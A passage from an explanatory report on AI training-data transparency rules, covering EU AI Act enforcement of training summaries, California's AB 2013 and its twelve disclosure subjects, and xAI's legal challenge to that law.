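The search took place before the EU could punish developers for leaving out a summary. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that it covers the summaries. The AI Omnibus amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever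 is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve subjects for the summary, including the "sources or owners of the datasets", copyright, personal information and the dates of collection. It does not require a list of domains or any information about who funded the text. The owner of a dataset is usually the organisation that compiled it, so even a very thorough summary could omit the name of a pink slime site's donor.

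One of the twelve subjects comes close to covering the loss of notices. It requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer could answer that its extractor removes footers, but "we removed duplicates and boilerplate to improve quality" would probably satisfy the requirement.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, and describes the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure names broad groups such as public material, partners' data and information from users, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Readers can't tell from those groups whether OpenAI trained on Metric Media, let alone on a site with a hundred pages.

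Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block even this much disclosure, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. It says a partial account of its sources could still help rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and can help people judge where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on November 18. The appeals court hadn't published a decision by November 28, so developers still had to comply.

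In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute supports California, arguing that the public needs accurate information about these systems and that the law doesn't seem to burden the company unduly. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company could undermine other AI disclosure laws. A future American law requiring developers to list domains or known sponsors would demand much more than AB 2013 and would probably face stronger versions of the same objections.
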